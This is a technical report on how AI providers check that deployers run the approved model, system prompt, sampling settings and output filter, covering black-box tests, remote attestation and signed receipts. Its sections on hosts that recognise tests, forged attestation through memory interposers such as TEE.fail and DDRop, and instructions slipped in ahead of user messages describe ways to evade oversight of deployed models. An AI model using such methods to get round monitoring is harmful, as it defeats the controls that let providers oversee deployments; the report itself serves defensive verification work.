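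Small changes in temperature were harder to detect. When the tester and the host had the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1. For one model on a mixture of hardware, the standard version of the test did no better than chance after 10,000 tokens when false alarms were limited to 1% of correct batches. A customer's change from 0.7 to 1 should be easier to detect because it is larger, but the experiments did not include a change of that size.

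If the seed is unavailable, a tester can measure how unlikely the endpoint's tokens are, on average, under the correct model. This takes about five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, including quantization. It is also easier to evade. In the researchers' tests, adjusting a quantized model's temperature until its average matched the original's reduced detection almost to chance.

These checks require the model's weights, so customers can run them on open models, but only the provider, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run them on a closed one. Providers also have reason to check their own services. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks.

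Sampling at temperature 0 involves no randomness, so a tester doesn't need the seed. In November 2025 the researchers tested five companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit copy, as advertised. The other three diverged further, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older message format and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

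Anthropic's own API rejects a temperature of 0 for Claude Fable 5.2. If Bedrock does the same, Anthropic could not use this shortcut on its newest models and would need AWS to reveal the seed or let Anthropic choose it.

### Testing for the approved system prompt

A tester who knows what the system prompt should be can compare a set of answers generated with that prompt to a set from the deployment. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method that compares the meaning of the answers. It converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, averages the lists within each set and measures how close the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see whether the observed gap is larger than chance would produce.

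The results of such a test depend heavily on the questions. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 42.9% of the variation in answers to school mathematics problems but only 1.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, where most prompts lead to similar answers. If an engineer at the airline added a line to the system prompt allowing refunds without approval, questions about luggage would probably never reveal it, so the provider would have to guess that refunds were worth asking about.

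The methods detect different fields, and their error rates come from different experiments:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can detect | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text and reference answers | A change in the model, precision or settings, without identifying which | Wrongly rejected 4.67% of correct endpoints and missed 18.67% of swapped models, in Zhang and colleagues' trial |
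| LLMmap | Answers to its own questions | Model identity | Wrongly rejected 3% and missed 5%, in the same trial |
| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the model | Model identity, quantization, fine-tuning and hidden jailbreak prompts | 5% false alarms by design; unreliable on 8-bit copies |
| Token-probability tracking | Token probabilities | Changes since an earlier check | Detected one step of fine-tuning |
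| SVIP | Codes that the host calculates | Model identity | Per query, wrongly rejected under 5% and missed under 3% |
| DiFR with a known seed | Text, the weights and the seed | Quantization and sampling settings | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit copies; unreliable for small temperature changes on mixed hardware |
| Prompt Detective | Text and the approved prompt | A different system prompt | Depends on the questions |

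### How Moonshot checks companies that host Kimi

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes the models' weights and tests other companies' deployments of them. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool checks why each answer ended, for example to call a tool, and what the tool call contained. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts matched Moonshot's API only 61% to 72% of the time.

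Moonshot later released a broader set of checks with its Kimi K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users kept reporting strange benchmark scores, many of them caused by wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then fixed the temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.95 on its own API when the model is reasoning. The new verifier first tests whether a host enforces such limits. It then gives the model tasks that expose particular faults. For example, mathematics problems with very long answers can reveal a faulty cache or quantization damage that short tests miss. One full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

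Some failures come from compatibility problems rather than a host's attempt to save money. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes running Kimi K2 on popular open-source serving software, traces such problems to outdated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation into the format a model expects. Moonshot works with the developers of such software to fix faults at their source, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can test before release. It also plans to keep a public leaderboard, which would give hosts a commercial reason to pass the tests even if they have no contract with Moonshot.

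This is the clearest example here of a provider checking deployments it does not run. It works best against honest mistakes, because most of the tests are public and a dishonest host could recognise the prompts and answer them with a correctly configured copy of the model.

### How many answers to sample

Faults that affect only some answers call for a different calculation. Suppose the airline runs a hundred servers, one of them has a compressed copy of the model, and 1% of answers come from it. If a checker can recognise every such answer, the chance of finding at least one in 300 random samples is

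1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The total number of answers hardly matters, so 300 samples are about as informative for two million requests as for twenty thousand. Rarer faults need more samples, about 3,000 for the same confidence if one answer in a thousand is wrong.

Real checkers miss some wrong answers. If they catch only one in ten of the compressed copy's answers, the chance of detecting the copy with 300 samples falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

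False alarms make the result harder to interpret. With Llama 3.1 70B as the correct model, SVIP wrongly rejected 3.13% of honest answers. In 300 samples, it would reject about nine answers from an honest host and about twelve from a host that took 1% of its answers from a much smaller model. Chance alone changes the count by about three from one set of 300 to the next, so the provider could not confidently tell the two hosts apart. It would need thousands of samples, or a second test of the rejected answers.

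The samples also have to be random. If the manager in the running example turns the output filter off for one afternoon, 300 answers from that morning won't reveal it. For this reason, *Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes persistent faults from intermittent ones. It treats hosts that change their behaviour depending on the request as a separate case.

### Hosts that recognise a test

A host that can identify test prompts can pass every test while running the wrong model for its customers. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks and send the matches to the correct model. Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia prompts, repeated ten times each, would be easy to spot. A temperature of 0 would also be easy to spot on a service whose customers rarely choose it, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a host could behave well only at that setting.

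Testers can make it harder for a host to recognise a test. Zhu and colleagues use prompts that resemble ordinary conversations and send each one only once, so the host has little repetition to notice. In simulations where hosts mixed in answers from the wrong model at random, their test performed better than the others they compared it with. But a host might still recognise the tester's account or payment card, however the prompts are worded.

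A better defence is to check a random sample of answers to real users, because the host cannot predict which ones the checker will pick. The provider already has the prompts and answers it would need on a direct API, but not on Bedrock. There, AWS would have to run the checks or hand over customers' text, which would revive the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

### Configurations that look alike

Even an honest host's answers may not contain the information a provider wants. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) separated Llama 3 70B from its 4-bit and 8-bit copies almost perfectly, but failed with the 8-billion-parameter version.

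*KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It accepted every 8-bit and 4-bit version tested, which is useful to someone who only wants to know which model is running. A provider also needs to know the precision, because some quantized models refuse fewer harmful requests.

The right model can also behave very differently under the wrong settings, which a check of the model's identity alone would not detect. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three shadow APIs, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

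An output filter is especially hard to test from outside because it has no visible effect on most responses. The provider could send requests that the filter ought to block, but the model may refuse them itself, which would not show whether a filter was on. The provider would need requests that the model answers and the filter blocks, such as a request to repeat a harmless code phrase that the airline had agreed to add to the filter's list. Even then, a successful test would show only that the filter worked for that request.

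Guan (2026), in *AEX*, calls tests of this kind inferential and proposes signed response records as a complement.

### Deployments the provider cannot query

If the airline's assistant is on its public website, the provider can question it as any passenger could. The provider usually cannot choose the seed or temperature there, and a booking assistant may refuse to continue Wikipedia passages. But the provider could still ask about flights and refunds, and the answers might reveal a badly wrong system prompt.

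A provider cannot test an assistant that only an airline's staff can reach, or a model on a classified network. It could ask the deployer to run the tests and report the results, but the deployer could run them on a correctly configured machine and serve its users from another. To rule that out, the provider would need evidence from the hardware that handles the users' requests.

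## How remote attestation works and how it can be defeated

Suppose a provider licenses its model to the airline, which runs it on a server in its own data centre. The provider wants to check that the server is running the approved software without relying on the airline's word. With remote attestation, a chip inside the server signs a statement of what the server loaded, using a key that the airline is not supposed to be able to extract. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract such keys or get chips to sign false statements.

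### The roles

RFC 9334, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards, names the participants in remote attestation. Its five main roles apply to the airline's server as follows:

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The protected part of the airline's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA |
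| Reference value provider | Supplies the values the evidence should contain | The provider, which built the approved software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The provider, or a service it trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The provider |

The airline has none of these roles, although it owns the server, starts the software and carries every message between the server and the provider. The protocol therefore has to produce the right result even if the airline tampers with the server, the software or the messages.

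### One attestation from start to finish

The airline first starts the approved software inside a TEE. On current Intel and AMD servers, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. When a virtual machine is protected as a TEE, the processor encrypts its memory and blocks the hypervisor's access. The airline's administrators can still switch the virtual machine off, but they are not supposed to be able to look inside.

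As the software loads, the hardware calculates a **measurement**. This is a hash, a short string computed from the software in such a way that changing a single bit produces a completely different string. When several components load in turn, the hardware can chain their hashes together:

*M*ₙ = H(*M*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *c*ₙ)

Here *c*ₙ is the component that has just loaded, *M*ₙ₋₁ is the measurement so far, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they load. If the airline replaced the output filter with a program that approves everything, the measurement would change. The airline could not adjust another component to restore the old value, because nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

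Next, the provider sends the server a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Without one, the airline could save a valid report in March, change the software in April and send the March report every time the provider asked.

The software in the TEE passes the nonce to the hardware, which puts it in a report together with the measurement and signs the result. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists the three checks that follow:

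1. The signature is valid, and its certificates lead back to the chip maker.
2. The measurement matches the **reference value**, the one the verifier expects from the approved software.
3. The nonce is the one the verifier has just sent.

The provider can calculate reference values in advance because it has the approved software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists an open-source tool that does this for AMD servers. The provider has to calculate a new value for each release. It also has to withdraw old values, or the airline could keep running a version with a known security hole and still pass attestation.

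By this stage the provider knows that a correctly configured machine exists, but the provider could be exchanging messages with a different one. To rule this out, the TEE creates a key for an encrypted connection and includes it in the signed report, and the provider accepts only a connection that uses that key.

This last step, tying the report to the connection, has proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing it. None prevented a relay attack, in which a client checks a genuine server but sends its data to a malicious one. The affected products include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

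Even with a perfect connection, the airline could answer the provider from a correct server and serve passengers from another, the same trick that defeats tests run by the deployer. The provider would also need evidence tied to the answers that passengers receive.

### Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's GPU mode

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both protect whole virtual machines. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains how they differ in producing reports. Intel gives each TDX processor attestation keys and firmware that trace back to Intel's root certificate. On an AMD server, a small security processor inside the main chip signs the report with a key unique to that chip, and the key's certificates trace back to AMD.

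Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a program instead of a virtual machine. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel plans to phase it out in favour of TDX (*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that TDX and SGX attestation both depend on the same small Intel program, which runs in a protected area of memory. Anyone who steals that program's key can forge reports for both.

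A language model does most of its calculations on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs have a confidential computing mode, with attestation evidence of their own. A provider needs evidence from both kinds of chip because each covers a different part of the work:

- The processor's report covers the software that receives prompts, loads the weights, picks each token and runs any filter. If the GPU were not in its protected mode, the airline might still be able to read or change the weights there.
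- The GPU's report covers the GPU itself. It does not establish what software is sending it work, so the airline could connect a genuine, protected GPU to a server running anything.

The processor and GPU reports also have to come from the same machine. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report, then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. In one test, a chat interface for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. The researchers did not need to break the GPU's security, because the check relied on the processor's report to link the GPU to the right machine.

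If a provider's model is so large that it is split across eight GPUs, the verifier needs evidence for all eight. The connections between the GPUs also need protection, because they carry intermediate results for every token.

### What attestation costs

Checking a report is quick. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) timed the process while testing an extra check on who holds a machine. The ordinary checks took about 14 milliseconds for an Intel TDX report and about 120 milliseconds for an SGX report sent to Microsoft's verification service. The extra check added about 5 milliseconds to each. At 120 milliseconds per check, checking a server every hour would take about three seconds a day.

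Some designs also use a TPM, a separate security chip found in many computers. Sakurai cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a TPM to produce a signed report and 300 milliseconds for a software TPM. Either delay is negligible if the provider checks a server once an hour, but would be noticeable if every passenger's question needed a new report.

Using a TEE to protect a service that only passes requests along also adds little delay. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the part of an AI router that handles prompts inside a TEE, so that the router's operator could not read or rewrite the prompts. This added about 6 milliseconds per request.

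None of these figures includes the slowdown from running the model in protected mode. The hardware has to encrypt data in memory and on its way to the GPUs throughout every answer. The slowdown therefore depends on how much data the model moves, and a system with eight GPUs moves more data between chips than a system with one. A provider should measure the slowdown on its own model before making attestation a condition of a licence, because a customer whose answers become noticeably slower has a reason to look for a way around attestation.

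### What a valid report shows

A valid report identifies the software that a genuine chip loaded. Outside tests often cannot distinguish an 8-bit copy of a model from the original, because the two can produce indistinguishable text, but the copy's files have a different hash. If the measurement covers the weights, the provider can confirm that the server loaded the exact build the provider tested, as the first clause of the running example requires.

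The measurement doesn't automatically cover the weights. They can be hundreds of gigabytes, and a server may load them only after the protected virtual machine has started. In that case, the measured software has to hash the weight files itself and refuse to run if the hash doesn't match the expected value. It has to check a settings file that tells the server to compress its key–value cache in the same way.

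Attestation identifies the code that is running but does not show that it is harmless. To address this, Xie and colleagues kept the protected part of their router to 851 lines and published it, so that anyone could read the code, rebuild it and compare the measurement. When they planted ten faults in the code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The software that serves a large model is much longer, and nobody can audit the weights by reading them. For the model itself, an attestation report can at most link the running copy to tests the provider ran earlier.

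A provider checking a customer has less reason to worry about this than a user does, because the provider wrote or approved the software. But the airline might want an audit, since it would be running another company's sealed program on its own network. The Department of Defense had a similar concern when it warned of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude.

A launch measurement also leaves out everything that arrives later. It stays the same if the airline changes the system prompt an hour after launch or sends a request with a temperature of 1, or if someone exploits a bug to take over the approved software while it runs. New reports would still carry a fresh nonce and a valid signature, but they would describe only what the machine loaded at launch.

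Bicakci makes a similarly limited claim in proposing attestation for AI systems that help assess grant applications. A rejected applicant could confirm that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules, but audits and human reviewers would still have to determine whether those rules were fair.

### When the deployer owns the machine

Most confidential computing products let customers check a company that runs machines for them. With Xie and colleagues' router, for example, the customer's software sends a prompt only after the operator's machine has passed attestation. A large cloud company may be curious or careless, but it has a reputation to protect and already keeps strangers away from its servers.

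A provider checking the airline has to use the same technology in the opposite direction. The provider does not fully trust the airline, but the airline has physical access to the server. It can open the machine and add parts, with no time limit and nobody watching.

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against that. Chuang and colleagues explain that server TEEs are designed for data centres, where the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security. Many customers nevertheless use them so that they don't have to trust the operator. One example is BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars each month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could steal its configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without being detected. A provider with self-hosting customers is in a similar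 position, because the people it needs to check also control the hardware.

### Physical attacks since 2025

Four recent attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory, to exploit weaknesses in how server TEEs encrypt memory.

Identical data stored at the same address produces identical encrypted text, so an attacker can look for patterns without the key. The processor also has no way to check whether encrypted data is current, so it will accept an old value in place of a new one. Earlier versions of SGX, for ordinary PCs, varied the encryption each time data was stored, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. Chip makers gave up some protection to support servers, which needed up to a terabyte.

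| Attack | Equipment cost | Hardware affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Exposed and corrupted protected data |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, with DDR4 memory | Exposed protected data |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Stole Intel attestation keys |
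| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Forged a TDX measurement |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. They said it needs only limited access to a server's motherboard and that an attacker could carry it out without leaving a trace. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of the Battering RAM and WireTap devices at $50 to $1,000.

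Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that newer servers were vulnerable too. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment needed at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with basic tools. They took attestation keys from Intel machines with fully up-to-date security, and could then sign any report they liked. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which is serious but does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD's attestation.

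The DDRop attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone could install the attack device in minutes, after which the rest of the attack runs in software. The device's $159 cost excludes labour and research, but the team has published its designs. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks on DDR5 could only observe the memory and had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice.

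The researchers used DDRop on Intel TDX in two ways. They read the memory of somebody else's virtual machine, which is the main concern for cloud customers. They also started their own virtual machine, running whatever they liked, and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one, which the processor then signed. A dishonest airline would want to use this second attack. TDX has an optional, stronger integrity mode that would prevent some tampering with other people's virtual machines, but De Meulemeester and colleagues say it would not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own.

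### How Intel and AMD responded

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position on such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its notice to customers about an earlier attack reported by De Meulemeester and others. The DDRop team told Intel and AMD about its findings before publishing them.

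The position is reasonable for a cloud data centre with guards and cameras. It is also partly a necessity, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. Sakurai does not expect a robust hardware fix soon either. A provider therefore has to assume that servers its customers buy today will stay vulnerable for as long as they use them.

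### Attacks that need only software

An airline that owns its server also controls the hypervisor, and TEEs are supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor. Three attacks on AMD processors suggest that they do not always do so:

- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory, or forge valid attestation reports.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.
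- *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

These attacks are easier to repeat than physical ones, because anyone with the right level of control can run the code. They can also be easier to fix, because AMD can often correct a flaw with new firmware, and a verifier can reject machines that have not installed it. The Milan attack is harder to fix. AMD's attestation keys change with each security update, but someone who has the underlying secret could presumably calculate the new keys too. A cautious provider would reject reports from that generation of processors.

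### Checking who holds the machine

Since the physical attacks need someone at the server, a verifier can reduce the risk by checking where the server is. Ordinary attestation does not reveal this, so Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds a certificate. An organisation that keeps a machine in a secure building signs the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that the signed identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence. If the machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

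Intel and AMD have their own versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way but only on Intel hardware. AMD offers registered cloud companies a signing key that shows which company a report came from. Chuang and colleagues report that users of TEEs have moved towards such checks since TEE.fail, and that some accept only particular processors they know are in secure places.

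The value of these certificates to a provider depends on who signs them. A certificate proving that the server belongs to the airline would only confirm that the airline can open the server. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

The certificates would be much more useful if the airline rented a protected virtual machine from a cloud company. The airline would still control the deployment, but the cloud company would hold the hardware, and the provider could check both the software and the location. To use an interposer, the airline would need help from somebody inside the data centre, which is much harder than opening a server in its own building. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders could still make such an attack possible.

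Under this arrangement, the airline would lose some of the independence that led it to host the model itself. A provider could reasonably let customers choose between using an approved data centre, where they can rely on attestation in their part of the safety case, and keeping the machine on their own premises, where they have to accept a model that is safe enough under any configuration.

### Ansari's assessment

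In the September survey of twenty governance mechanisms, Ansari rates attested inference "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or scaling up. Ansari attributes the delay to companies' product decisions. Google, for example, sells protected virtual machines with attestation but did not offer attested inference through its Gemini API. Amazon had comparable building blocks but did not expose them to customers through Bedrock, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference.

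That picture may be slightly too pessimistic. Ansari, whose evidence dates from 22 May 2026, leaves out Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that its OpenAI service largely repeats OpenAI's own. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions. Bicakci also says that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, though this doesn't mean Anthropic offers it as a product.

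The rating concerns whether customers of a large AI service could check that service, whereas here the provider wants to check the airline. The provider does not have to wait for an API to offer attestation, but it does have to build software that customers can run, keep a list of reference values and persuade customers to accept it.

Ansari then rates each mechanism against developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners of low, medium and high capability, which makes twelve combinations. Ansari rates attested inference adequate in two, partial in six, inadequate in one and not applicable in three. The two adequate ratings are against a deployer and a fine-tuner of medium capability. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a modified model would no longer match the reference value. Filters and other controls on a model's behaviour cannot detect the change this way.

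The rating for medium-capability deployers looks too generous for a machine on the deployer's own premises. Ansari's paper is dated 10 September, four days before The Hacker News reported on DDRop, but TEE.fail had been public for almost a year. A company that can run a large model can afford a few hundred dollars of equipment and an engineer to install it. It is also odd that attestation is rated adequate against a medium-capability deployer but not a low-capability one, since anything that stops the stronger adversary should also stop the weaker.

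Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The other three, rated partial, are attested inference, signed records of tool calls, and limits on how many requests a customer can send. A state might compromise the chip maker's keys or attestation service, or order a data centre within its borders to open a server.

Attestation would offer Anthropic little in a case like Claude Gov. Even if every server in the Department of Defense's classified networks produced valid reports, Anthropic would receive them only if the Department released them. The Department or its contractors would also control access to the machines. Attestation could help an honest government customer catch its own mistakes, such as an outdated model on one server. But if the customer wanted to mislead Anthropic, a valid report would be weak evidence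 that it had not done so.

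## Attesting system prompts and sampling settings

The airline's system prompt and temperature usually arrive with each request, after the hardware has taken its launch measurement, so a valid attestation report does not cover them.

The measurement can miss even settings stored in files. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system that Meta built to run AI on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken the measurement. The files contained environment variables, which are named settings that an operating system passes to programs. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that an attacker might have used them to inject code. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and Meta fixed most of the critical ones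 before launch.

Engineers have three ways to bring prompts and sampling settings under attestation. They can build the settings into the measured software, so that changing a setting changes the measurement. They can route every request through a gateway program that rejects requests that break a policy. Or they can have the server sign a receipt for each request, so that someone can check the settings later.

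### Building settings into the measured software

Bicakci's design for assessing grant applications measures the model, prompt template, scoring rules and security settings at launch. For each application, the software inside the TEE combines the prompt, the rules and the application into one input. It then signs a record containing hashes of the input and the output. An auditor can check the record without reading the scoring rules.

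One step, cleaning the documents, runs outside the TEE. Applicants might hide instructions to the model in white text or file metadata, so ordinary software first cleans each document and logs a hash of the original and of the cleaned version. An auditor who doubted the cleaning would have to repeat it and compare the results.

Sampling settings can go into the measured software too, if nobody needs to change them often. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a method for running safety benchmarks inside a TEE, sets the temperature to 0.1 for summarising, 0.25 for classification and 0.3 for detecting toxic text, and also specifies top-p and a seed.

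A booking assistant's prompt changes more often than a benchmark does. If a provider had 500 self-hosting customers and each edited its prompt once a week, the provider would have to approve 26,000 new reference values a year. Many prompts also contain the date, so the measurement would have to cover a template and the code that fills in the date. Building settings in therefore works best for settings that rarely change, such as the numerical precision or the highest permitted temperature.

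### A gateway that rejects bad requests

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the design closest to what the airline's safety case needs. The hardware measures software that contains a publicly available filter and its configuration. The software then loads the developer's private AI agent and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls. Each answer comes with a signed attestation that contains a hash of the user's message and the answer. The user can confirm that the filter ran, and the developer can keep the agent secret. The attestation does not show that the filter caught everything it should have.

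A provider could extend this design to all four clauses of the running example. It would give the airline one package containing the model server, a gateway, an output filter and a policy file. The hardware would measure the whole package at launch. When a passenger asked to move a flight to Thursday, the gateway would check the airline's settings before passing the request to the model, and the filter would check the answer before it left the TEE.

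| Clause | What the launch measurement covers | What the software checks on each request | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot M | The expected hash of the weights, which the server checks as it loads them, and the cache settings | Nothing more | The airline answers some passengers from another server |
| Approved system prompt | The approved template | The prompt matches the template | The airline puts extra instructions in the passenger's message |
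| Temperature of 0.7 or lower | The limit | The request states a temperature, and it is within the limit | The gateway and the model server interpret the request differently |
| Output filter on | The filter's code and settings | The filter has approved the answer | The airline relies on a filter outside the TEE |

The provider would receive an attestation report when the server started, then a signed record for each request with the time and the result of each check. It would not need the passenger's message.

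The fourth clause holds only if the filter runs inside the TEE. If the airline ran the filter in its website software, a manager could turn it off without changing the measurement. A filter inside the TEE that relied on an outside service for its verdicts would have a similar weakness, because whoever controlled that service could make it approve everything.

The second clause has a less obvious gap, which is that the airline's software could leave the system prompt alone and insert "Refunds need no approval" before the passenger's words. The gateway would receive an approved prompt followed by what looked like an ordinary message. To prevent this, the passenger's phone could encrypt the message so that only the TEE could read it, as WhatsApp does. But the airline would probably also write the phone app, and could insert the sentence there before encryption.

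Requests that leave out the temperature also need care, because one program may treat an empty field as missing while another does not. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for producing cryptographic proofs about API answers, avoids this by encoding an absent field, a null value, an empty string and an empty list differently. The gateway must also forward the exact copy of the request it checked, because a setting could otherwise change after the check.

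It is safer for the gateway to reject a bad request than to correct it. Xie and colleagues argue that if attested code rewrites requests, the attestation shows only that the rewriting code ran, not that the user's exact request arrived. Their own router forwards every request unchanged, so it could not enforce a temperature limit. The measured image does fix the list of services the router may contact, which prevents the operator from redirecting prompts elsewhere.

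A policy gateway would need more code than that router because it has to interpret the requests it checks. Xie and colleagues counted 1,236 lines of code in their router and, by the same method, 10,434 in the nearest open-source alternative, which also chooses between AI companies and handles payments. A gateway that only compared a prompt and a number with fixed rules could probably stay near the lower figure, though the filter would add more code.

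### Receipts for individual requests

A **receipt** is a signed record binding one request and its answer to the configuration that produced it. Guan's proposed protocol provides part of this by adding a signed object to each answer, containing hashes of the request and the answer. The client chooses whether the request hash covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, the hash also records which of the listed fields were missing, so a router cannot quietly add a temperature that the airline left out.

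Routers sometimes have good reasons to change a request. Suppose the airline sends a temperature of 0.2 for a model that does not accept one, and the router removes it. In Guan's protocol, the router signs a receipt linking the hash of the original request to the hash of the new one. Anyone who has the original request and knows the router's rule can recompute the second hash and confirm that the router changed nothing else. If several routers handle the request, each adds a receipt, and the last hash in the chain is the hash of the request the model processed.

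Long answers arrive in pieces, so the protocol also chains the pieces' hashes together, much the way hardware measures software as it loads. If someone removes, reorders or alters a piece, the final value changes.

The receipts are only as trustworthy as whoever signs them. Guan states that the receipts do not prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt, and suggests combining them with a TEE that holds the signing key. The TEE's measurement would show whether the software could add text to a prompt.

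*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of evidence into one Intel TDX report, along with evidence from the GPU. For a single answer, the software hashes the question, the model, the answer and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). For a chat, it adds a hash of the conversation so far. The software hashes each input only after loading it into protected memory, so the airline could not swap a file after it was hashed and before it was used.

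This design would cover the airline's system prompt if the software treated the prompt as part of the question. The design has no separate field for temperature or other sampling settings, so an answer sampled at temperature 1 could carry the same kind of valid report as one sampled at 0.7. This looks easy to fix, since developers can add their own measurements.

*EigenAI* (2026) includes the sampling settings in its signed requests, which specify the rules for choosing tokens, the seed, the software package, the GPU type and the driver version. With all of these fixed, rerunning a request produces exactly the same text, so a checker with the weights and matching hardware can rerun it instead of relying on a signature.

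Other receipts cover tools. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) has a gateway sign the request and any tool calls but not the surrounding prose, so that harmless changes to the prose don't cause false alarms. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs the record. If the airline's assistant charged a passenger's card, the payment company would sign a receipt that the airline could not forge. On a direct API, by contrast, the provider may never learn that the charge happened.

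An airline could also show the provider only its favorable receipts. Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss a related trick, in which an operator runs the same question several times and presents the best result. They suggest that the checker publish random values that expire, or ask for proof of a whole conversation. The TEE could also number its receipts, so that a jump from 17,301 to 17,303 would reveal a missing one. But the count would have to survive a restart, and the airline might try to restore an older copy.

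Numbering does not help if some passengers' questions go to an ordinary server that issues no receipts. If the assistant is public, the provider could ask it a few questions as a passenger and then require the airline to produce a receipt for each conversation. The airline could not produce a valid receipt for an answer that came from the ordinary server.

### How much a receipt should disclose

A receipt can contain the settings themselves, hashes of them, or only a statement that the settings satisfied the policy. Including the settings is most useful to the provider, because if it later decided that the limit should have been 0.5, it could search old receipts for higher values. But a system prompt may contain business secrets, and Bedrock customers have already objected to sharing their text with a model provider.

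A hash is enough to check whether a prompt matches an approved version. But if the hashes differ, the provider cannot tell whether the airline corrected a comma or removed the rule about refunds.

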